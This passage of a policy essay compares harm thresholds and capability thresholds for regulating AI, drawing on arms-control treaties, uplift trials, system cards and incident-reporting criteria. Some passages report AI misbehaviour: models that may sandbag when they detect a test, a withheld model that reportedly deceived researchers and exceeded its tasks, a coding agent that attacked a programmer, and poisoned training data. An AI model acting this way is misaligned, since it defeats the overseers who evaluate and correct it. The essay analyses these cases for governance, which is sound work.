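In principle, a harm threshold should cover targeting tools better than a capability list does, because it counts deaths whether or not an officer approved the strike, but the existing thresholds probably would not. Shoker and Dorsey observe that laws such as Illinois's SB 315 require companies to assess catastrophic risks, but that such frameworks have historically left out targeting tools. One reason is that these laws list the kinds of conduct they cover, and a strike that an officer approved is not obviously the unsupervised act of a model. California's SB 53 also exempts the lawful activity of the federal government. Legislators can therefore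 write the same gap into a harm threshold, and may have much the same motives for doing so.

The recent laws build on voluntary commitments that the companies made earlier. Shoker and Dorsey suspect that this is a common cause of these problems, since dangers that the companies did not list are likely to be missing from the statutes too.

### Chemical weapons: lists inside a general ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, deals with unlisted dangers better than any AI rule so far. It lists chemicals but does not rely on those lists to define what is forbidden.

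Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical is a weapon unless somebody intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Under it, a drum of chlorine is lawful at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon if someone drops it from a helicopter, even though chlorine is on none of the convention's lists.

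Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention states that its lists, called schedules, identify chemicals for verification. Leaving a chemical off the schedules therefore creates a gap in inspections, but its use as a weapon is still banned. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and factories now use in large quantities to make plastics. Governments have to declare scheduled chemicals and accept inspections, under rules that get stricter from Schedule 3 to Schedule 1.

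The Novichok nerve agents tested this arrangement. Soviet chemists developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, and Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the programme, revealed its existence in 1992, before the convention was signed. Governments still left the agents off the schedules, probably in part because listing them would have meant publishing their structures.

On 4 March 2018, somebody used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to them, died that July after using a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denied involvement.

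The Novichok attack in Salisbury in March 2018 was already illegal under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the convention's schedules did not list Novichoks. Smearing a nerve agent on a door handle to kill someone is not a permitted purpose, so the agent counted as a chemical weapon. Governments argued about who was responsible, but Russia did not defend itself by arguing that Novichoks were unlisted. The convention's members agreed in November 2019 to add them to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. From then on, any member that held Novichoks had to declare them.

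Two months later, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. The convention's inspectorate found a nerve agent that closely resembled the newly listed ones. The agent was not itself on the list, but the general ban still covered it.

The general ban has also been ambiguous about law enforcement, which is one of the permitted purposes. In October 2002, Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in a gas based on the anaesthetic fentanyl, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years over whether law enforcement could include the use of such chemicals. In December 2021, the members decided by a majority vote, with Russia opposed, that it does not include spraying people with chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

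So the convention combines a broad ban, which leaves room for argument at the edges, with precise lists that inspectors use to decide where to look. An AI treaty could do the same by forbidding the release of systems that pose a stated risk of mass harm and listing the capabilities for which every developer must test. The routine tests would not cover a dangerous capability that nobody had listed, but releasing a system that had it would still be illegal.

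The Chemical Weapons Convention supports harm thresholds only indirectly, because its general ban depends on purpose rather than severity. The Salisbury poisoning violated the ban even though it killed one person, far fewer than any harm threshold proposed for AI would require. A purpose test works for chemicals because a factory can show what its phosgene is for. A general-purpose AI model can be used for almost anything, and its developer nearly always has good intentions. A ban based on purpose could cover a person who sets out to make a weapon with AI, but it would rarely apply to the company that released the model.

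### Environmental warfare: three adjectives and their definitions

The environmental modification treaty is a closer match for a harm threshold. Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam, hoping rain would wash out enemy supply routes. After this became public, the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a ban, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text in December 1976. Article I forbids hostile use of environmental modification techniques "having widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" on another member state.

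The negotiators evidently saw that governments would argue over each adjective, so they recorded what they meant in a set of understandings that accompany the treaty:

| Word | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| Widespread | An area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres |
| Long-lasting | A period of months, or approximately a season |
| Severe | Serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets |

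The first two definitions are useful because an official could apply them with a map and a calendar. If an army caused a flood covering 50 square kilometres for ten days, for example, the flood would be neither widespread nor long-lasting. Because the treaty uses "or", it would still forbid the flood if it was severe, but the definition of "severe" only replaces one adjective with two others. The negotiators were able to put figures on area and time, but not on how much harm is too much, which is the part that a harm threshold for AI most needs. California's legislators did choose a number of casualties, even if it was arbitrary.

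The understandings also list examples of what environmental modification could cause, such as earthquakes, tsunamis, changes in ocean currents and damage to the ozone layer. The negotiators agreed that hostile use causing any of these could be presumed to have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, so an official need not measure the harm in these clearest cases. The negotiators described the list as incomplete.

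The definitions apply only to that treaty, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions shows how much they matter. It forbids methods of warfare expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment. The damage must meet all three conditions, and the protocol defines none of them. Many of its negotiators took "long-term" to mean decades, whereas a season is enough under the environmental modification treaty.

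In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, which burned for months and darkened the sky over a large area. Under the 1976 treaty's definitions, the effects were surely widespread and long-lasting. Under the protocol's wording, lawyers argued that damage lasting months or a few years was not long-term. Neither agreement bound Iraq at the time. Even if the 1976 treaty had, it defines a technique as the manipulation of a natural process, and Iraq could have argued that setting fire to an oil well is not that. Like SB 53's harm threshold, the treaty's applies only to harm caused in certain ways.

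Mexico and some other countries raised a different objection during the negotiations. They wanted to ban all hostile modification of the environment, because a threshold seemed to permit anything below it. A government that flooded one valley for a week could cite the treaty's figures in its defence. An AI law that starts at 50 casualties would also seem to permit harm below that number.

### Does vagueness deter evasion?

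Mexico's objection raises the question of whether drafters should want precise limits. With an exact limit, companies know how close they may go. If OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold acceleration, a company that reaches four and a half times the old speed still complies. If the limit is a perplexity score, the company can concentrate on the second stage of training. A company that is unsure where the limit is may stay further from it.

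Tax law offers some support for this. British tax advisers became very skilled at designing schemes that obeyed every detailed rule but defeated the rules' purpose. In 2013 Parliament added a general anti-abuse rule, which applies to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. This wording is useful because it is very vague, so an adviser can't design a scheme to sit just outside it. Parliament kept the detailed rules because ordinary taxpayers need to know what they owe.

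A court decides whether a tax adviser's scheme is reasonable, but with most AI red lines, developers decide for themselves whether they have crossed them. They will tend to interpret vague words in their own favor, though not necessarily dishonestly. Vague rules also disadvantage cautious companies, which stay well back from an unclear line and lose customers to bolder competitors.

One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule will sometimes stop a harmless model, but outsiders can see whether a company has obeyed it. Other participants thought AI was changing too fast for any fixed line, and five clearly preferred requirements to report and disclose. Reporting is easier to agree on, but someone still has to decide how a government should respond to the reports.

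The effect of a vague threshold also depends on who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic did something similar when it struggled to rule out its threshold for entry-level research, and promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A vague threshold catches more models under this kind of rule, because every doubtful case counts as a crossing until the developer shows otherwise. If a regulator instead had to prove that a model had crossed the line, the same wording would let nearly every doubtful case through.

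## Verifying a capability and verifying a harm

An inspector can prove that a model has a dangerous capability by observing a single success, such as the model breaking into a well-defended server. Failed tests can never quite prove that the model lacks the capability, because a better prompt or another week of attempts might have worked.

With a harm threshold, the hard part is usually showing that a model caused the harm. Hospitals can count deaths and insurers can add up losses, but neither can see the conversations in which a model may have helped an attacker. The developer can see those conversations but seldom learns what the user did next. If the threshold limits the risk of harm rather than harm that has already occurred, the inspector still has to run the capability tests and must also make estimates about attackers and defences.

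### How tests understate ability

An evaluator can miss a model's ability by prompting the model poorly. Language models often do better when the user breaks a task into steps, supplies an image or points out a mistake. A good biologist may not know any of these techniques, so in some of its tests Anthropic pairs biologists with people skilled at using language models.

Refusals also lower scores. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could help with biological weapons, refusals tended to distort expert exercises, trials with volunteers and some of the automated tests. The company therefore took several of its scores from an earlier version without the usual safeguards. Even that version sometimes refused, and it was not the version customers received.

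A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes and may be better at acting covertly. An evaluator who sees a low score then cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

Until 2015, Volkswagen misled car regulators with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut its diesel cars' pollution while the tests lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model could, without anyone intending it, learn in training to behave differently when tested. AI developers can also monitor their models in ordinary use, but they can't safely wait for a customer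 to attempt a biological weapon before finding out whether a model can help build one.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Test scores can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The best models now outperform experts on several tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. But specialists write the questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are hard to learn from text.

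In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

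All participants worked on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, to assemble pieces of DNA, and to produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The last was to measure RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

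| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that outside forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models did not significantly increase the number of people who finished the core tasks. But so few people in either group finished that the trial is only weak evidence that the models had no effect. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

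There were signs that AI helped modestly. The group with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves somewhat less weight because they turned to the combined analysis only after the planned one had so few successes to work with.

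Whether an uplift trial is precise enough depends on how much uplift a government can tolerate. In the earlier worked example, a government that expected 10 attacks a year could tolerate an elevenfold increase in the chance of success, while one that expected 100 could tolerate only a doubling. For the three core tasks together, the trial's plausible range for the change in success is 0.69 to 2.35 times. That would reassure the first government about this part of an attack, but the second still could not tell whether the models were over its limit.

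The trial also helps explain why high scores did not lead to success. Models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and those who used the models most did no better at cell culture than the rest. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The trial tested mid-2025 models, so its results do not show that the much stronger models available in December 2026 are safe. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out before the trial had finished, and the results appeared six months later. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to obtain materials and equip a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do.

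Developers usually cannot wait for evidence like this. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help beginners make a weapon. The trial's results came nine months later and suggest that the decision was cautious.

### Judging Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show how a company applies a threshold when the evidence is this uncertain. The company calls its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and the higher one, for novel weapons, CB-2. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to tell with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It treats its recent models as though they do and applies the matching safeguards, so it doesn't have to settle the question.

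For CB-2, Anthropic does have to decide whether a model could replace one of the few specialists whose scarcity now holds back novel weapons. It decided that Mythos 5, an earlier 2026 model, could not, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

The evidence on Mythos 5.1 was mixed. Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, a 3 on the scale, while another gave it 0. An inspector who hired only one chemist could have reached either conclusion.

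In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, working with an expert in using language models. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

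This looks like a model making up for missing expertise, and Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely closed the gap in that scenario. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, because the model produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. That decision is defensible because protecting a crop differs from designing and using a weapon, but someone who gave more weight to the crop exercise could have decided the other way.

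Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, relies largely on comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model in these tests and still had several of the same weaknesses, so it received the same verdict, CB-1 but not CB-2. Comparing a model with its predecessor is quick and often sensible, but relying on it routinely is less safe because many successive modest improvements can add up to a large one.

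Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its results. Graders estimated that scientists would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted plans without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier. Of 32 participants, 27 thought that without the model they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed. But no plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic again decided the model had not reached CB-2.

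Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it. The question is fair because it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken a rule with no pass mark. He also doubts that these methods would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

A numerical threshold doesn't always settle whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the pace of progress, and the company judged that Opus 5.5 had not caused a sustained doubling. It also decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, a decision Mowshowitz objects to. He reports that in early November METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The best estimate is just under a doubling, but the range extends well above it, so the answer depends on whether Anthropic has to show that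 it is below the threshold or a critic has to show that it is above.

A developer can also reword a threshold that has become hard to judge. Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in 2026 to cover only the replacement of scarce experts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a novel weapon. The narrower definition is easier to test but leaves more of those routes untested.

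### Measuring perplexity

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 to base common limits partly on perplexity would replace some of these judgements with a calculation. An evaluator gives a model a text and records the probability it assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) before seeing it. Then:

> perplexity = (1 ÷ probability of the whole text)^(1 ÷ number of tokens)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing at random among four options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a capability limit would set a minimum perplexity.

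Perplexity can mislead when comparing models that divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same text the same overall probability, but the first divides it into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,500. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of 4, although they predict the text equally well. Evaluators can avoid this by dividing the log probability by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens.

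They would also need a text that no model had seen in training, and access to the version of each model from before the second stage of training, which companies seldom release. A company that wanted to stay within the limit could train its model on less of the kind of writing used in the test, but still on plenty of code and mathematics. An inspector would have to look at the training data to detect this.

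Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's own perplexity figures and offering to work with others on the problem. His main objection was that perplexity does not reflect the second stage of training. Evaluators testing for CB-2 examine something close to the real danger but cannot agree on a score. Perplexity would give them a score they could agree on, but a model could become much more dangerous without the score changing.

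### Ten incidents and eight criteria

A harm threshold requires someone to notice the harm and connect it with a model. To test how well this works, Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Was AI one of the causes? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude incidents of this kind, such as military ones? |
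| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a CBRN weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? |
| 5. Harm | Does the harm belong to a recognised category, and is it at least 4 on a five-point scale of severity? |
| 6. Spread | Would containing the incident take more than one country? |
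| 7. Irreversibility | Is there permanent damage in one country that affects others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems share? |

The assessors apply the criteria in order. They discard an incident that fails either of the first two or meets none of the others. If an incident meets the third, they immediately escalate it, which means that governments should coordinate a response. The middle result is an alert, for incidents that call for shared information or support.

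| Incident | Result | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for espionage | Escalated | Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign |
| Users of Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalated | Thousands of users acted without coordinating |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalated | Reports included deaths and stays in hospital |
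| Russian military intelligence ran fake news campaigns | Escalated | Several campaigns made up one pattern |
| A pro-Russian network planted false stories in AI training data | Escalated | Ten chatbots repeated its claims 33% of the time in one audit |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Researchers got in within three minutes |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Nobody identified the model or its operator |
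| Indian police broke up an alleged ricin plot | Discarded | Nobody confirmed that AI was involved |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discarded | Existing rules exclude military uses |
| OpenAI allegedly did not report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discarded | AI could have given warning but did not cause the attack |

Five incidents were escalated, two led to alerts, and three were discarded. The criteria worked best for sudden, serious events with a clear chain of cause and effect, such as the espionage campaign. At least one discard was reasonable, since it would be odd to hold a model responsible for a plot it may have had nothing to do with. But the discards show how much depends on the first two questions, since an incident can fail them before anyone considers how many people it hurt.

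Two of the escalations were less certain than they appear in the table. When the assessors used the severity scale's numerical descriptions, neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add those up. The assessors escalated them after considering many incidents together, which seems right, but another team might have stopped at level 3.

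The test is small, and Gomez and colleagues chose the cases and applied their own criteria to them. They did not check the ten incidents one by one against the EU AI Act or California's SB 53. Their criticisms of those laws come from reading them in light of the test.

### Four reasons for missing an incident

Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four features of the rules. One is that many reporting duties begin only after someone has confirmed harm, and the developer may never see that harm.

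They slightly misread SB 53 when they describe it as counting a theft of model weights that leads to death, bodily injury or property damage. That wording comes from the law's whistleblower chapter, where it helps define which employees the law protects. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the duty to report incidents to the state uses a narrower definition, which covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. The law therefore has a larger gap than the one they criticise. If thieves used a stolen model to take $100 million from bank accounts, the financial loss would not make the theft of the model reportable.

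They are right that SB 53's trigger for deception applies even if no harm has occurred, although the developer must still consider the risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage to apply it. They leave out a duty that partly makes up for the gap. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

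Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Under the third of the eight criteria, confirmed help with such a weapon would be reported straight to governments, but SB 53's incident rules would apparently not require a report, because nobody was hurt.

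Rules also miss harm when they assess each incident separately, as SB 53 does. Nobody can say whether a chatbot user would have become ill without a particular conversation, but a pattern may be visible across many conversations. By contrast, EU rules require financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

Another cause is legal wording that nobody can test. Gomez and colleagues' main example is the EU's category for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. They put SB 53 at the other extreme and treat its two large figures as the thresholds that trigger it. That is only partly right. The figures define catastrophic risk, but a single injury is enough when someone steals the weights or the developer loses control of the model. Their example of a breach that causes psychological harm to 10,000 people would probably still not trigger the law, since psychological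 harm is not obviously a bodily injury.

The fourth cause, and the hardest to fix, is that reporting rules are designed for incidents with a beginning and an end, but some harms continue all the time at a low level. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Requiring a report for that figure would produce one every week, and people would soon stop reading them, but not requiring one would leave out what may be one of the larger harms from AI.

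Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring AI harms the way banks monitor fraud. Banks expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Developers would agree on common categories of harm, monitor them continuously, and report unusual increases. The suggestion is practical, but it treats the starting level of harm as normal. If chatbots were already harming many people when monitoring began, developers would not have to report that harm unless it increased.

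The 500,000 figure also doesn't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Some users would have had these symptoms anyway, and some may have turned to the chatbot because of them. To separate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need a comparison group like the one Hong and colleagues used to study laboratory skills. Verifying a harm can therefore require the same kind of trial as verifying a capability.

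Sometimes developers have none of the evidence. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even perfect data sharing among AI companies would not have revealed the pattern.

### The 150-kiloton limit

A precise limit can also be hard to verify. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which barred underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves recorded far away.

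The same explosion produces stronger seismic waves in some places than in others. American seismologists had worked out the relation between power and magnitude mainly at their site in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies on colder rock that carries waves better, so applying the Nevada formula there would overestimate the power of Soviet tests. Because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, an error of a third of a unit changes the estimated power by a factor of more than two.

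In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violating the treaty, while many seismologists thought the Soviet tests complied. American officials said seismic estimates could be off by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300. The United States would not ratify the treaty until it trusted the estimates, but the geological data that would have improved them were to be exchanged only after ratification.

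The two governments broke the deadlock by allowing measurements at each other's test sites. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion there, using a buried cable that the shock wave crushed as it spread. A protocol signed in June 1990 gave both sides the right to measure large tests on site, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed. The two governments had also agreed not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations.

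A benchmark score is a little like a seismic reading from a nuclear test. It is easy to collect, but its usefulness depends on the formula that relates it to the danger. Laboratory trials can show whether that formula is right. The geology of Kazakhstan stayed the same between nuclear tests, but a formula that fits mid-2025 models may not fit their successors. An AI treaty would need to recalibrate the formula regularly, and would probably need a similar tolerance for small errors.

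### Who gets to look

Access to AI models still depends mostly on their developers. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, but gave outside evaluators versions with and without safeguards to test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among those who tested that model before release.

The version of a model that an inspector tests strongly affects what she learns. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. An inspector who tests Fable may learn more about the safeguards than about what the model can do. To measure its capability, she needs Mythos, which is available only to organisations that Anthropic approves.

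Anyone can test a public model's safeguards, but the results can change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same biology questions on different days. In early November, the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. An inspector who verified a limit on behaviour on release day may therefore need to check it again within weeks.

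The law adds fairly little so far. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, and a company that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the enacted law has no such requirement. Under SB 53, officials who review the definition of a frontier model should prefer one that outsiders can verify, but the law has no similar provision for the capability thresholds that developers write for themselves.

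Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly. But if the company's threshold is "significant" help, the auditor must either accept the company's interpretation of that word or supply another. Qualified people can reach very different judgments, as the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 did.

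Outsiders may also be unable to examine the models that matter most. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly restrict systems with advanced coding or research abilities to internal use. Researchers gave competitive advantage and scarce computing power as the main reasons. SecureBio cannot test models that are unavailable to the public, and California keeps the summaries it receives about internal use confidential.

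## Matching the response to the breach

The response to a breach can be too weak or too strong. If a company that releases a model able to help build a biological weapon faces only a small fine, it may simply pay. If every doubtful test result shuts a model down, companies will be reluctant to run the tests. International lawyers have dealt with a similar problem for much longer, because a state that overreacts to a wrong can start a war.

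### Countermeasures and self-defence

The mildest response open to a wronged state is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as expelling diplomats. Estonia's 2021 position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, lists retorsion first, then countermeasures and, in response to an armed attack, self-defence.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state but is lawful because that state broke the law first. For example, a state that has been unlawfully hacked might suspend the landing rights that a treaty gives to the other state's airline. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. The victim must be trying to make the other state comply, not to punish it. Normally it should first ask that state to stop and offer to negotiate. Where possible it should choose measures it can reverse, and it must end them once the other state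 complies. A countermeasure may not involve force, and it must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake.

A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and only if the force is necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary if no peaceful measure would stop the attack. Australia requires the response to be proportionate "in scope, scale and duration". Germany does not require the victim to use the same means as the attacker, so a state could respond with missiles to a cyberattack that counts as an armed attack, if nothing milder would end it. France regards self-defence as provisional, and would stop using force once it had repelled the attack or the Security Council had taken over.

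To judge whether a countermeasure is proportionate, lawyers compare it with the injury the victim has suffered, but they usually compare force in self-defence with what it takes to end the attack. The difference matters for AI because a model that crosses a capability threshold may not have injured anyone. A regulator then has no injury to compare the response with, but can still ask what it would take to remove the danger.

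### The gap below an armed attack

Suppose a state's hackers burn out the pumps at a small waterworks in another country, and engineers replace them within a week. Most governments would probably call this a use of force but not an armed attack. The victim may therefore take countermeasures but may not reply with force.

The United States recognises no such gap. William Taft, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argued in 2004 that a gap would encourage states to make a series of small attacks in the hope of avoiding a forcible reply. The US position still requires a proportionate reply, so it would not permit a war over some pumps. In the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*, Schmitt calls the US position "less supportable" than the majority view. Bruno Simma, a judge at the International Court of Justice, suggested a compromise in 2003 that would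 allow limited defensive force against attacks too small to count as armed attacks.

Taft has a point about small attacks, but the gap also gives governments some protection against their own mistakes. If the victim blames the wrong state for the broken pumps, it starts a dispute about landing rights, whereas under the American rule it might have bombed that state. Brazil, which wants a narrow reading of self-defence, worries particularly about cyber operations, because doubts over who was responsible can make it impossible to check whether a state is abusing the right.

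### What severity and capability can each grade

The severity of harm is a natural basis for a graded response. Most people would accept that a developer whose model contributed to 1,000 deaths deserves a harsher penalty than one whose model contributed to a single injury, and a legislature can write a scale of penalties to match. But an official can apply the scale only after the harm has occurred or when she can foresee it with some confidence.

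A capability threshold allows earlier action than a threshold based on harm, but it gives less guidance on what to do because it doesn't separate minor breaches from serious ones. A model that barely passes a test of weapons knowledge and one that passes it easily have both crossed the threshold, and the test does not show whether anyone is likely to use either model in an attack.

Developers make their responses somewhat more graduated by setting several thresholds. Anthropic modelled its early safety levels loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, which let technicians handle harmless bacteria on an open bench but require sealed suits for Ebola. OpenAI's High and Critical levels also trigger increasingly strict safeguards. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a similar arrangement at G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which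 increases scrutiny as a model's capabilities cross defined thresholds.

These scales are graded by danger, so the people who set them have already considered severity. Biologists put Ebola on the top level because of the harm it does to people. A developer that sets a higher level for novel weapons than for known ones has likewise judged that novel weapons could do more harm, even if it never states a number of deaths.

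### Responding to early signs

A developer can also respond to abilities that tend to come before the dangerous one. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes early-warning thresholds, capability levels at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Google DeepMind already runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one of the company's critical levels.

For loss of control, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes indications and warning, a method borrowed from intelligence agencies. The agencies decide in advance which events they would expect to see before an attack, such as an army cancelling leave, and then watch for them.

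The response to early signs should be mild, because many of them will be false alarms. If only one in ten models that trigger a warning would go on to cross the red line, halting all ten would stop nine acceptable models. Running another month of tests on all ten would be much less disruptive.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

One recent response was to withhold a model entirely. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the Astra model it had released earlier that month, because the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers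 and went beyond its assigned tasks.

The reported problem was the model's behaviour, so neither a list of forbidden capabilities nor a harm threshold fully explains the decision. Capability still made the behaviour more worrying, because OpenAI expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, and a deceptive model can do more damage when nobody is checking each step.

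Withholding the model seems proportionate. OpenAI lost revenue and suffered some embarrassment, but it could still fix the model or build another, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company acted without anyone outside having to prove anything. But outsiders could not have insisted that it withhold the model, and OpenAI decides what "the bar" is.

Anthropic has responded even earlier, before there was a model to test. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen its security first. Neither a capability test nor harm could have triggered this delay, so Anthropic had to rely on its expectations about what the model would be able to do.

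### Fines and deadlines

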